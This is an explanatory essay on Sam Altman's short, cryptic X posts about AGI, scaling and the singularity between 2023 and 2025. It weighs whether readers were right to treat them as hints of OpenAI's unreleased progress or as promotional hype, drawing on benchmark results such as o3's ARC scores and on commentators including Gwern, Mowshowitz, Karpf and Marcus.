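# Sam Altman's short X posts on AGI and the singularity, 2023 to 2025

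## What Altman posted, and what he said he meant

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk and other technologists, and has run it since 2019, apart from a brief removal in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, he wrote several very short posts about the future of artificial intelligence on X, a social network called Twitter until July 2023. Two became famous: "there is no wall", from November 2024, and "near the singularity; unclear which side", from January 2025. Neither named a product or result. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had something it had not yet released, and others that Altman was trying to attract interest. People online call this habit vague-posting, which means dropping hints that invite speculation without stating anything checkable.

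### The terms

Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to carry out any task a human can. People in the field disagree on the exact threshold, and Altman has not set a firm one. In January 2025, as Sherwood News reported, he said he had no "deep, precise answers" about how skilled or autonomous such a system must be. He thought a lot of people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. Whether a forecast that AGI is near proves right can therefore depend on the definition used. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

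The singularity is a supposed point at which AI progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the idea through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both modelled it on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil extended the curve back to the first chemistry after the Big Bang and forward to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. He expected intelligence to then spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh focuses on whether machines will at some point improve their own intelligence exponentially fast and soon surpass ours. He doubts they will, though he doesn't doubt superhuman AI itself. Takeoff usually means the period in which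 AI moves from about human level to far beyond it, often by speeding up its own development.

Scaling means improving AI models by using more data, more computing power and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Fortune (2025) traces much of the enthusiasm for it to a 2020 OpenAI paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which reported that performance follows a power law in model size, data and computing power, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the input cuts the model's error by about the same percentage. Progress is therefore predictable but expensive, because each further cut takes ten times the input of the one before.

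### Why a few words on X become news

Altman's very short posts get news coverage that most chief executives' would not, mostly because of where he posts them. AI researchers, company heads, investors and fans follow one another on X, and Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes people in the industry announcing, arguing over and sometimes breaking news there before other media catch up. The researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in an X post in 2025. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned on X with a thread of safety concerns, which passed 100 million views. People in AI used the site this way before Musk owned it. He completed his purchase of Twitter a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants in the AI race were already connected there when it began.

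People who follow AI are still a tiny part of X's users, as Axios points out, and Meta's rival Threads had more daily mobile users by January 2026. But rumours and arguments start among this small group and then reach reporters and investors. According to QOSHE's *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), Altman uses X to tease product announcements, troll competitors, share "cryptic proclamations" and try to be funny, which is close to normal behaviour for a chief executive in AI. Using X is awkward for him because Musk, its owner, is now both a competitor and an opponent in court.

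Altman types in lower case. According to one teacher's analysis, relayed by the newsletter Surface Area, the style comes across as off the cuff, like a message from a friend, although Altman had 2.2 million followers when he was removed as OpenAI's CEO in 2023. His posts read like private asides from someone who has seen OpenAI's unreleased models, which invites readers to look for hidden meaning even where there may be none.

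Reporters and fans also chose which of Altman's posts became famous, mostly repeating the short, strange ones. He posted plenty that was plain. In February 2023, for example, *ChatGPT creator* (Hetzner, 2023) covered his prediction that AI would be a "force for economic empowerment" and make a lot of people rich. The posts that follow are therefore not a representative sample of what he wrote, and they don't show how often he hinted at things.

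### The posts of 2023

On 26 February 2023 Altman proposed a new version of Moore's law, in which the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every 18 months. A quantity that doubles at that rate grows about a hundredfold in ten years. Unlike transistors, which can be counted, intelligence has no agreed unit, and nobody has measured how much of it the universe contains. LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* collected some of the reactions. An AI scientist at Meta complained that the statement was too vague to take seriously, because Altman had not explained "intelligence" or whether "universe" meant the actual universe. The software engineer Grady Booch asked what Altman was talking about. Carl Pei, a co-founder of the phone maker OnePlus, said the rule might hold on Earth but asked who could know about the rest of the universe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist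 and persistent critic of the industry, offered a rival law in which the hype around AI doubles every 18 months. Readers of Kurzweil would have recognised both the chip-industry curve and the cosmic scale from his work.

On 18 September 2023, an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had been achieved internally, meaning inside OpenAI. The account had a small following among people who watch for leaks. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, the account had correctly predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned an OpenAI model code-named Gobi months before the press did. Most people still ignored the claim. Then on 26 September, Altman wrote "agi has been achieved internally" in a comment on the Reddit forum r/singularity. Cheung (2023) noted in *Sam Altman teases AGI* that it was his first Reddit comment in seven years.

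He soon edited it, adding "obviously this is just memeing, y'all have no chill!" and saying that "when agi is achieved it will not be announced with a reddit comment", according to DailyAI. Some readers accused him of trolling people who were worried. Jorterder, a user of the forum LessWrong, published an investigation concluding that Jimmy Apples, the source of the rumour, was a credible insider. A commenter objected that the investigation counted among his correct predictions a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022, which nobody could confirm.

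The same words appeared on X and on Reddit, but from different speakers. The Algorithmic Bridge sensibly concluded that the force of such a claim depends on who makes it, and warned that outsiders would have no good way to check it if Altman ever made it seriously. His joke about OpenAI's secrecy worked rather well, but it did not calm speculation, because it showed his audience that he read the rumours about his company and was willing to play with them.

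A month later, Altman wrote that he expected AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The copy in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* is timestamped 1:19 AM on 25 October 2023, when it was still 24 October in California, and shows 3.7 million views. Lee (2023) treated the post as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. It is the most substantial of the 2023 posts. Events could in principle contradict Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would come first, although he gave no date or test for either ability. He also did not say what the strange outcomes might be.

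### "there is no wall"

In February 2024 Altman returned to scaling, writing that scaling laws are "decided by god" while the constants "are determined by members of the technical staff". The joke works because a scaling law is an equation with a general shape, which researchers discover and cannot choose, and some constants, which depend on how well they build and train the model. It also reflects a real belief that the upward trend is a fact of nature and that OpenAI's engineers only decide how efficiently to follow it. Nine months later, Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall' in an apparent response* (2024) cited the post as evidence that he regarded the laws as preordained. In August 2024 he had also posted a photograph of strawberries, which prompted speculation of its own.

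In September 2024, Altman said on the writing podcast How I Write (*Sam Altman*, 2024) that writing was not his gift and that he valued it mainly as a tool for thinking. He wrote a lot of very short emails and kept his planning documents short too. He admired the investor Peter Thiel for coming up with "very evocative, very short statements" that stick in the mind, and said, "I don't know how to do that". He also said that unclear communication was mostly a symptom of unfocused thinking. He was talking about essays, emails and plans, so it would be unfair to hold every post on X to that standard. Still, he plainly liked brevity and understood the effect of a memorable phrase.

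Seven weeks after the podcast came out, on 14 November 2024, Altman posted the four words "there is no wall". *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) gives the timestamp as 1:06 AM. He seemed to be answering press reports that OpenAI's next model had improved only moderately on GPT-4 and that more data and computing power were bringing diminishing returns. Marcus had already used the wall metaphor in a March 2022 article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and he responded to Altman within hours by asking where GPT-5 was.

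O'Toole, who nominated the post as AI quotation of the year on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, took it to mean that Altman believed nothing was blocking progress toward superhuman AI and beyond. Most people probably read it that way, but Altman did not specify in the post which wall he was denying. He may have meant that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was still improving models as much as before. Or he may have meant that AI progress as a whole would continue, if necessary by other routes, such as synthetic data or further refinement of models after training, both of which Business Insider said the labs were exploring. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment.

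### The six-word story

In an interview published on 8 November 2024, Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025, and Altman answered "AGI". On 4 January 2025, in his first X post of the year, Altman wrote that he had always wanted to write a six-word story, and gave it: "near the singularity; unclear which side."

Unusually, Altman explained this post. A few minutes later he added a second one in brackets, which Fox Business quoted in full. He wrote that the story was supposed to be about either "the simulation hypothesis" or "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens", and added "i like that it works in a lot of other ways too".

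The simulation hypothesis is the idea that we are living inside a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for taking it seriously in 2003. Suppose that some advanced civilisations run a great many detailed simulations of their own past, with conscious people in them. Simulated people would then vastly outnumber the original ones, and someone who seems to be living in the early twenty-first century should consider it likely that they are simulated. Under this hypothesis, "unclear which side" in Altman's six-word post can be taken literally. We seem to be living shortly before the singularity, but if a civilisation that has passed it is simulating us, then the singularity has already happened and we are on the other side of it.

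The second meaning depends only on the shape of an exponential curve, which has no corner. From any point on the curve, the part behind looks flat and the part ahead looks steep, and the view is the same from every other point if you rescale the axes. If AI progress speeds up further progress in this way, the people living through it won't see a particular day when it takes off, and the decisive step might be an unremarkable improvement inside a laboratory that only historians would later identify. On this reading, Altman was saying that the takeoff might have already begun, and that neither he nor anyone else could tell.

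Neither meaning involves a secret result at OpenAI, and the second nearly rules out the kind of announcement excited readers were waiting for. But Altman did not withdraw the word "near" in his follow-up, and wondering which side of the singularity you are on assumes that it is close. He also declined to choose between his two meanings and welcomed others, which is reasonable for someone writing a very short story but less reassuring from the head of an AI company. On 20 January he told his followers to cut their expectations "100x".

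### Later in 2025

After four weeks of restraint, Altman posted on 17 February 2025 that trying GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, had been "much more of a 'feel the AGI' moment among high-taste testers" than he expected. (The capitals come from BGR, which printed the post.) "Feel the AGI" is insiders' slang for sensing, while using a system, that general intelligence is close. Altman did not identify the testers or describe what the model had done for them.

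This time Altman soon gave details. When GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February, he described it in a longer post, which Windows Central's *Sam Altman on GPT-4.5* quoted. He called it "the first model that feels like talking to a thoughtful person" and said he had been astonished at getting good advice from an AI. He also called it "a giant, expensive model" and said OpenAI had run short of the chips it needed to give all its paying customers access at once. So for Altman, at least, the feeling of AGI had been about conversation and advice, which is much less than most people would take the slogan to mean.

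On 5 August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman wrote that "something smarter than the smartest person you know" would someday soon be running on a device in your pocket. BGR's *Sam Altman Seems To Be Teasing GPT-5 Powering OpenAI's Hardware* took this as a hint about a gadget that OpenAI was expected to launch in late 2026. The post fits at least as well with the open models OpenAI had released that week, which people could install on their own machines.

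The following night, on the eve of the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying battle station from *Star Wars*, which fans readily connected with GPT-5. The practical details were in other posts. 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI's 'longer than usual' GPT-5 reveal* reported that OpenAI had already announced a livestream, and that Altman said it would be "longer than usual", at about an hour.

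In September Altman said that AI Twitter and AI Reddit felt "very fake" in a way they had not a year or two earlier, now that people had begun to talk like AI (Fortune, 2025).

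## Readers who took the posts as hints of real progress

Readers had a sensible reason to search Altman's posts for news. OpenAI's staff work with a model for months before customers can use it, and Altman sees the results. Until the release, outsiders have only leaks, rumours and insiders' stray remarks to go on, so even a joke from the chief executive might be informative.

A vague remark can carry information if Altman is more likely to make it when results inside the company are good than when they are poor. If an expensive training run had just failed, he would probably be less keen to joke about a hard test, because the public would soon see the failure. But if he would have made the same joke either way, readers can't learn anything from it. Two episodes from 2024 allow a check, because OpenAI showed a new model about five weeks after each hint.

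### The strawberry photograph

On 7 August 2024 Altman posted a picture of strawberries growing in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". Less than four weeks earlier, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) had revealed the Strawberry project, citing an internal document its reporters had seen in May. According to VentureBeat, rumours about the project dated back to a November 2023 report about a model called Q*, which some OpenAI staff thought could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI.

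TechRadar's *Everyone thinks this picture of strawberries is teasing a major ChatGPT update* (2024) allowed that Altman might be teasing impatient fans or just showing off his garden, but argued that a fruit picture was out of character because he only posted about AI. He had already alluded to a product in May, when he posted the word "her", the title of a film about an AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson, on the day OpenAI launched the talking model GPT-4o.

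Readers were confident that the strawberries signalled a release but disagreed about which model it would be. One user quoted by Business Insider wrote, "STRAWBERRY SUMMER RELEASE CONFIRMED". Saha (2024), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman teases project strawberry*, found that some people expected an upgrade to GPT-4o and others GPT-5. TechRadar more or less treated Strawberry and GPT-5 as the same thing. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI could be about to drop Project Strawberry in huge ChatGPT upgrade* (2024), counted four strawberries in the picture, suggested a new version of GPT-4, and repeated a rumour that a model would arrive that week.

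OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that the company's internal name for it was indeed Strawberry. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) reported that the new kind of model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o.

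So the photograph pointed to something real, but o1 was not GPT-5. OpenAI reset its numbering to 1 to mark a new series and said it would go on developing GPT models alongside it. It also warned that GPT-4o would remain the better choice for many common uses in the near term. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the date of Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, which was a year to the day after the photograph. (The user who announced a summer release was right, with ten days of summer to spare.)

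The photograph added very little to what the press had already printed. The Information thought it "almost certainly" referred to Strawberry, and guessed that Altman was being cheeky because the name was already public. If so, he could have posted it after reading the Reuters story, without any new result inside OpenAI. Later in August, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that researchers aimed to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot as soon as that autumn, citing two people involved in the work. That article was a much better basis for a forecast than the photograph.

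Altman also replied to iruletheworldmo, an anonymous account that was posting strawberries and hinting at a breakthrough. The account wrote "Welcome to level two" and asked how he felt, and he answered "amazing tbh". "Level two" referred to OpenAI's five-level scale of progress toward AGI, on which chatbots are level one and "reasoners" are level two. Haynes, who later wrote about being taken in by the account, had thought its talk of the singularity must be crazy until Altman joined in, and was soon refreshing the feed every few minutes for clues. "Level two" turned out to be a fair description of o1, but anyone who had read Reuters could have guessed that. Altman's reply made the account more credible, and followers could not tell whether he intended it to.

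### "In your heart, do you believe we have solved that one"

The exchange under Altman's November 2024 post "there is no wall" is better evidence, because it concerned a specific test. Will Depue, who worked at OpenAI, joked that scaling had hit a wall of "100% evaluation saturation", meaning that models scored so close to the maximum on the usual tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Altman called him an underrated tweeter. Another user asked about ARC, a test by the AI researcher François Chollet on which models were still far from the maximum score. Altman replied, "In your heart, do you believe we have solved that one, or no?"

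ARC, a 2019 test, measures how well a system handles a kind of problem it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares, each paired with the grid produced by applying an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised facts help little, but most people find the puzzles easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives o1's best result as 32%. It gives the best result by any system before o3 as 53%, from a hybrid that developer Jeremy Berman built around a rival company's model. Judging by public scores, the answer to Altman's question was no.

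On 20 December Altman and the test's organisers presented the results of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave two scores on 100 puzzles that the organisers had kept from the public. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%, at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to do the same work. These dollar figures are estimates, which the organisers have since revised as OpenAI's prices changed. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the cost of the 1,024-attempt run when the scores came out.

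The organisers called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that nobody could have got it by throwing more computing power at GPT-4. They also attached a good many caveats:

- OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. The organisers had not tested a version without that training, so they could not tell how much it had helped.
- The model still failed some very easy puzzles, and Chollet did not think it was AGI.
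- Early tests suggested that a new version of ARC might bring o3 below 30%, while a smart person could still score over 95% with no training.
- The old version was wearing out anyway, since a combination of many cheap programs could now reach 81% on a private set of its puzzles.

When OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, it confirmed that this was a different version from the one that had earned the famous score in ARC Prize's tests.

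OpenAI had not "solved" ARC by the organisers' standard. Their grand prize required 85% from an efficient, open-source system, and o3 passed 85% only in the run that broke the spending limit. In a looser sense OpenAI had nearly solved it, and a reader who answered yes to Altman's question in November would have been right about a big jump that the public record gave no reason to expect. This is the best single piece of evidence for reading his posts as hints. But because he had asked a question, the same words would have looked like a rueful admission that ARC was still unsolved if o3 had scored 40%. He also did not say whether OpenAI had run the test yet or what a high score would cost.

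### January 2025

The six-word story reached a wider audience two weeks after o3's scores, and some of the press presented it as a warning. Fox Business called it a "cryptic, concerning tweet" about a "disturbing concept" and defined the singularity as the point at which technology moves beyond human control, "potentially wreaking havoc on human civilization". Altman had not mentioned havoc, but a reader who starts from that definition will find "near the singularity" ominous. Fox Business also treated his answer to Garry Tan as a hint that AGI could take off in 2025. It did, however, print his explanation of the six-word story and concluded that the meaning was ambiguous even to him.

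People closer to the field were reading the general mood of OpenAI's staff as well as single posts. The best-known example is a LessWrong comment from that January by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. He thought OpenAI people had become "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter", and that watching the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 might explain it. He later said he meant Altman, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown and several others, but not iruletheworldmo.

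Branwen also proposed a mechanism, in which a reasoning model tries a hard problem many times and mostly fails. When one attempt reaches the right answer, the lab cuts out the dead ends and keeps the solution. The next model trains on many such solutions and learns to find quickly what its predecessor found only by long search. It can then find answers to harder problems by searching, and those answers become training data for the model after it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, describes the same loop: a developer uses extra computing power to improve performance on a task, then trains on the resulting data. Branwen compared the effect to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose rating kept going up.

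Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released the most powerful version of o1 at all. He thought a strong model might be most useful for training its successor, so a lab could reasonably keep it private. If he was right, outsiders would have more reason to study what insiders let slip.

Other commenters objected that the loop needs some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A computer can test code or check a sum, but it is less clear what would count as a correct summary of a book. One commenter doubted that there was any euphoria to explain. Nobody could confirm that the accounts making the wildest claims belonged to OpenAI employees, and the confirmed employees were mostly staying quiet or playing things down. Branwen also had doubts, including that this kind of training might raise test scores once, after which progress would return to normal. The gains that followed were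 real but took a lot of computing. On OpenAI's charts, o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1, and the benefit was roughly what o1 would have got from writing three times as much before answering.

Branwen added that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and that he was only trying to work out what its staff believed. But Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported that Branwen had claimed OpenAI was on the edge of a breakthrough, and said his comment had fuelled rumours that the company had already secretly built AGI. Brown, one of the people whose mood Branwen had been trying to judge, wrote that week that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Three days later Altman told fans to lower their expectations.

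Expectations about AGI also change quickly. Wiblin (2026) recalls that the belief that AGI would arrive soon spread through the AI world after o1 and o3, but that by the second half of 2025 people were forecasting even later dates than they had before reasoning models existed.

### Believing their own hype

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and worries about its dangers, drew a narrower conclusion. In November 2024 he considered Altman's post "there is no wall" alongside press reports that new models were disappointing their makers. He was sure that people at the leading labs at least "believe their own hype", but very unsure how much of it to believe himself. He thought there was a substantial chance that progress would become much harder, but expected AI to keep improving fast for a while even if it did.

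In January he wrote in *AI #99* that OpenAI's employees were claiming to know how to build superintelligence, not hinting that they already had it, as many readers believed. He advised readers to take the labs' claims about the promise and danger of AI "both seriously and literally", because the people making them were sincere and had information outsiders lacked, though they were also biased. He made an exception for anything a company says about its own products, which he considered empty hype until proven otherwise. Applied to Altman, that rule would mean listening to his claims about where AI is going and ignoring his posts about strawberries.

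In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz took Altman at his word that OpenAI was now aiming at superintelligence, and told readers to listen, because "this is what they plan on doing". He did not trust Altman's character, though, and in the same essay called Altman's claim not to have been sneaky with his old board "very clearly false".

Sincerity rules out bluffing, but sincere people are often wrong about the future. Most staff at an AI lab chose to work there because they expect AI to matter enormously. They also see the same internal results and talk to one another all day, so optimism among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than optimism among fifty independent observers. They can see how fast their models have improved, but not whether the next step will work or how the public will react. Before GPT-5 came out, Altman told reporters it was something he never wanted to go back from, and compared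 it to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen. He may well have meant it. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) described how badly the public reacted to the launch after his Death Star picture had helped to excite them.

Altman's jokes could also lower a careful reader's expectations. In January 2025 he predicted that people would panic that o3 was smarter than them, ask ten minutes later what was for dinner, and ten minutes after that complain that o3 was bad and slow and that OpenAI should hurry up with o4. Mowshowitz wrote that this changed his view of o3 substantially. He had been scared that o3 might be much better than outsiders realised, but someone who had seen a model like that would be unlikely to predict that people would be bored with it within twenty minutes.

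### Hits and misses

The obvious objection is that people remember the hints that came true and forget the others. They retell the ARC exchange more readily than the week of "level two". Readers can also decide afterwards what a vague post was about. They count the strawberry post as a hint of o1, but they would have counted it as a hint of GPT-5 if that had come first. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, released o1 in September and announced o3 in December, so readers could match anything Altman posted between May and December to a major announcement within about four months of it.

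It is fairer to judge a hint by what it added to the public record on the day Altman posted it. By that standard, the photograph added almost nothing. The ARC reply added something, because it concerned a named test on which outside examiners soon reported a score far above anything published, but one good case is not enough to show that his hints were generally reliable.

A commenter who replied to Branwen gave a reason to expect some honesty. Hinting becomes less useful with repetition, because supporters lose faith if the hints prove empty, and rivals take the next one seriously if the hints prove true. But the commenter added that if followers never check which predictions came true, the person hinting has no need to care whether the hints are true.

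## Readers who took the posts as promotion

Many readers thought Altman's hints helped OpenAI whether or not they were true. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors gains if people believe it will soon do something extraordinary, and a vague post on X costs nothing and is hard to prove false. Their best example came in January 2025, when Altman told his followers to calm down after weeks of hints and rumours.

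### January 2025

Altman posted his six-word story about the singularity on 4 January. Within two days he had also published a long blog essay, *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), in which he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year, and said OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, called this "a fresh pitch". Hanna and Bender (2025) discussed the essay a week later on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which makes fun of AI hype.

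Nolan later wrote, incorrectly, that Altman had also predicted in this essay that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Altman used the phrase in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he published in September 2024, and added that "it may take longer". Fortune (2024) calculated at the time that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days nearly fourteen. The mistake is small, but it makes Altman seem to have been giving dates during the January excitement.

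OpenAI's staff were also dropping hints. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this as a suggestion that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence.

By the middle of the month, the most extreme hints were coming from anonymous X accounts. According to Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, accounts including "Satoshi" and "Riley Coyote" began behaving like OpenAI insiders without offering proof. They implied that a newly trained model had surprised and frightened the company's researchers. Gwern Branwen's comment about the optimism of OpenAI's staff went viral at about the same time. After the press reported that OpenAI had built a biology model, GPT-4b micro, the accounts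 added a breakthrough in "health and longevity" to their story. They were soon promising superintelligence in "weeks, not years". Satoshi also claimed to be blackmailing OpenAI's leaders into allowing the leaks, which Ruthenis found a little hard to believe.

On 17 January 2025, Noam Brown, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media". He saw good reasons for optimism but said that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence and was still at an early stage of using the approach behind o1.

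The speculation continued on the Sunday, when Axios' *Coming soon* (2025) reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", and that several OpenAI staff had told friends they were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Altman was also due to brief US officials behind closed doors on 30 January. But Axios also quoted Brown and warned that AI investors have reason to exaggerate small advances to raise valuations. The briefing was less mysterious than it sounded, since OpenAI had announced it itself, according to The Decoder. In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz (2025) did not accept the briefing as evidence of a secret advance. He thought officials ought to get one anyway, because a new administration had just arrived and OpenAI was about to release o3.

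On 20 January 2025 Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI would not deploy AGI the following month and had not built it. He promised "some very cool stuff" but asked followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x". The anonymous accounts lost enthusiasm. That week OpenAI released an agent called Operator, at first only to customers on its most expensive plan.

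### Who was making the hype

Altman's post annoyed some of his keenest followers. One was Chubby, an X commentator who is enthusiastic and optimistic about AI, and whose reply Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI #101*. Chubby thought Altman was blaming the community for the hype and called this "a blatant insult". Chubby pointed out that Altman had posted the strawberries, written the story about the singularity (which Chubby called a haiku) and said the path to AGI was clear, while his employees had been discussing superintelligence in front of an audience of millions. "We all found it exciting," Chubby wrote, and many people had joined in.

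Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI and its employees were creating the hype and should be more responsible about the expectations they set. He had no objection to the post of 20 January, though he thought Altman could have worded it better and that the need for it showed there was a problem. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, made a similar point more sharply, suggesting that if Altman was so opposed to hype, he might want to reproach himself for the six-word story, which had come across as "a strong hint".

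Chubby was right about the general atmosphere. Altman had spent more than a year teaching fans that his jokes might be clues, so he had little reason to complain when they looked for clues. But he was denying two specific claims, that OpenAI had built AGI and that it would deploy it within weeks, and he had posted neither of them. Chubby's list of complaints also included a remark by the White House national security adviser, which was not really Altman's fault. Ruthenis could trace none of the mid-January rumours to a named OpenAI employee. McAleer's hint was about knowing how to build superintelligence, which is far from having built it.

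Ruthenis was "slightly inclined" to think that OpenAI had orchestrated the whole thing. The anonymous posts, the biology news and the Axios story had all arrived within about three days, which looked suspicious, but the Axios story itself was the deciding factor. Ruthenis felt sure that Axios had coordinated it with OpenAI, and took its line about "jazzed and spooked" staff as a reference to the hype on X. Axios cited sources in the US government and leading AI companies, so OpenAI may well have contributed to the story, but that would not connect the company to the anonymous accounts. Ruthenis also suggested a more mundane explanation that would fit Satoshi rather well, which was that AI had acquired the sort of hangers-on who promote worthless cryptocurrencies.

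### Distrust beyond X

By October 2024, some critics had already stopped trusting Altman's statements. That month David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, argued in the Atlantic that OpenAI's primary product was "stories". Karpf (2024), in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, pointed out that the company had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, while reportedly spending $7 billion a year. A week earlier, in "The Intelligence Age", Altman had predicted that AI would fix the climate, help people settle in space and discover all of physics.

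Karpf thought such predictions worked by always placing the breakthrough in the near future. People picturing a benevolent future AI, he argued, pay less attention to current AI's false answers and heavy energy use, and regulators stay out of the way while investors build empires. He had seen the same pattern in the dot-com boom, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. He advised judging AI companies by their results.

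It's good advice, and it works well for a post like the six-word story, which offers no results to judge. But Karpf's own reading of the results did not hold up well. He wrote that for most people the technology appeared to have plateaued, and eleven weeks later OpenAI presented o3. He also quoted Altman's admission that o1 seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. Someone interested only in selling the product would be unlikely to volunteer that.

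Gary Marcus has made the complaint most persistently. When Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, Marcus compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors. Wilkins reported their exchange in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Altman wondered whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest", and said "we deliver", citing hundreds of millions of happy users. Marcus answered that he thought the hype was "harming the world" and that he would be singing OpenAI's praises if Altman had not helped to massively overstate what the technology could do.

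Altman had the stronger argument about the Theranos comparison, because ChatGPT works and Theranos's blood tests didn't. But Marcus was attacking the promise that superintelligence is close, and a popular product is no evidence of that.

In January 2025 Marcus had also accused OpenAI of having "deliberately structured" its presentation of o3 to make the model seem closer to AGI than it was. His charge partly concerned FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had barred Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, from disclosing this until the day OpenAI announced the result. Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied that the company had downloaded the problems long after fixing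 o3's training data and had not used them to guide its development. Mowshowitz thought this seemed to settle the matter for o3, and attributed the secrecy to habit. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the affair, saw few reasons to trust OpenAI's communications, "especially their 'tweets from various employees.'"

Another common complaint is that OpenAI tells different audiences different things, such as that it will transform the world economy and that nobody needs to worry much about the consequences. Readers who follow Altman closely often get this impression, but proving it requires comparing dated quotations. Even if the quotations conflict, he might be choosing which parts of a complicated view to share with each audience, which is less serious than having no settled view. Most of the X posts are too vague to contradict anything, so they don't help settle the question.

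Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (April 2026) said that many of Altman's statements seemed more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. It added that even if he meant them, they often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel.

### Insincere, useful or misleading

That "even if" is important because critics of the posts tend to combine three charges that need different evidence. Altman could believe everything he writes and still profit from it, and a joke can mislead people without anyone intending it.

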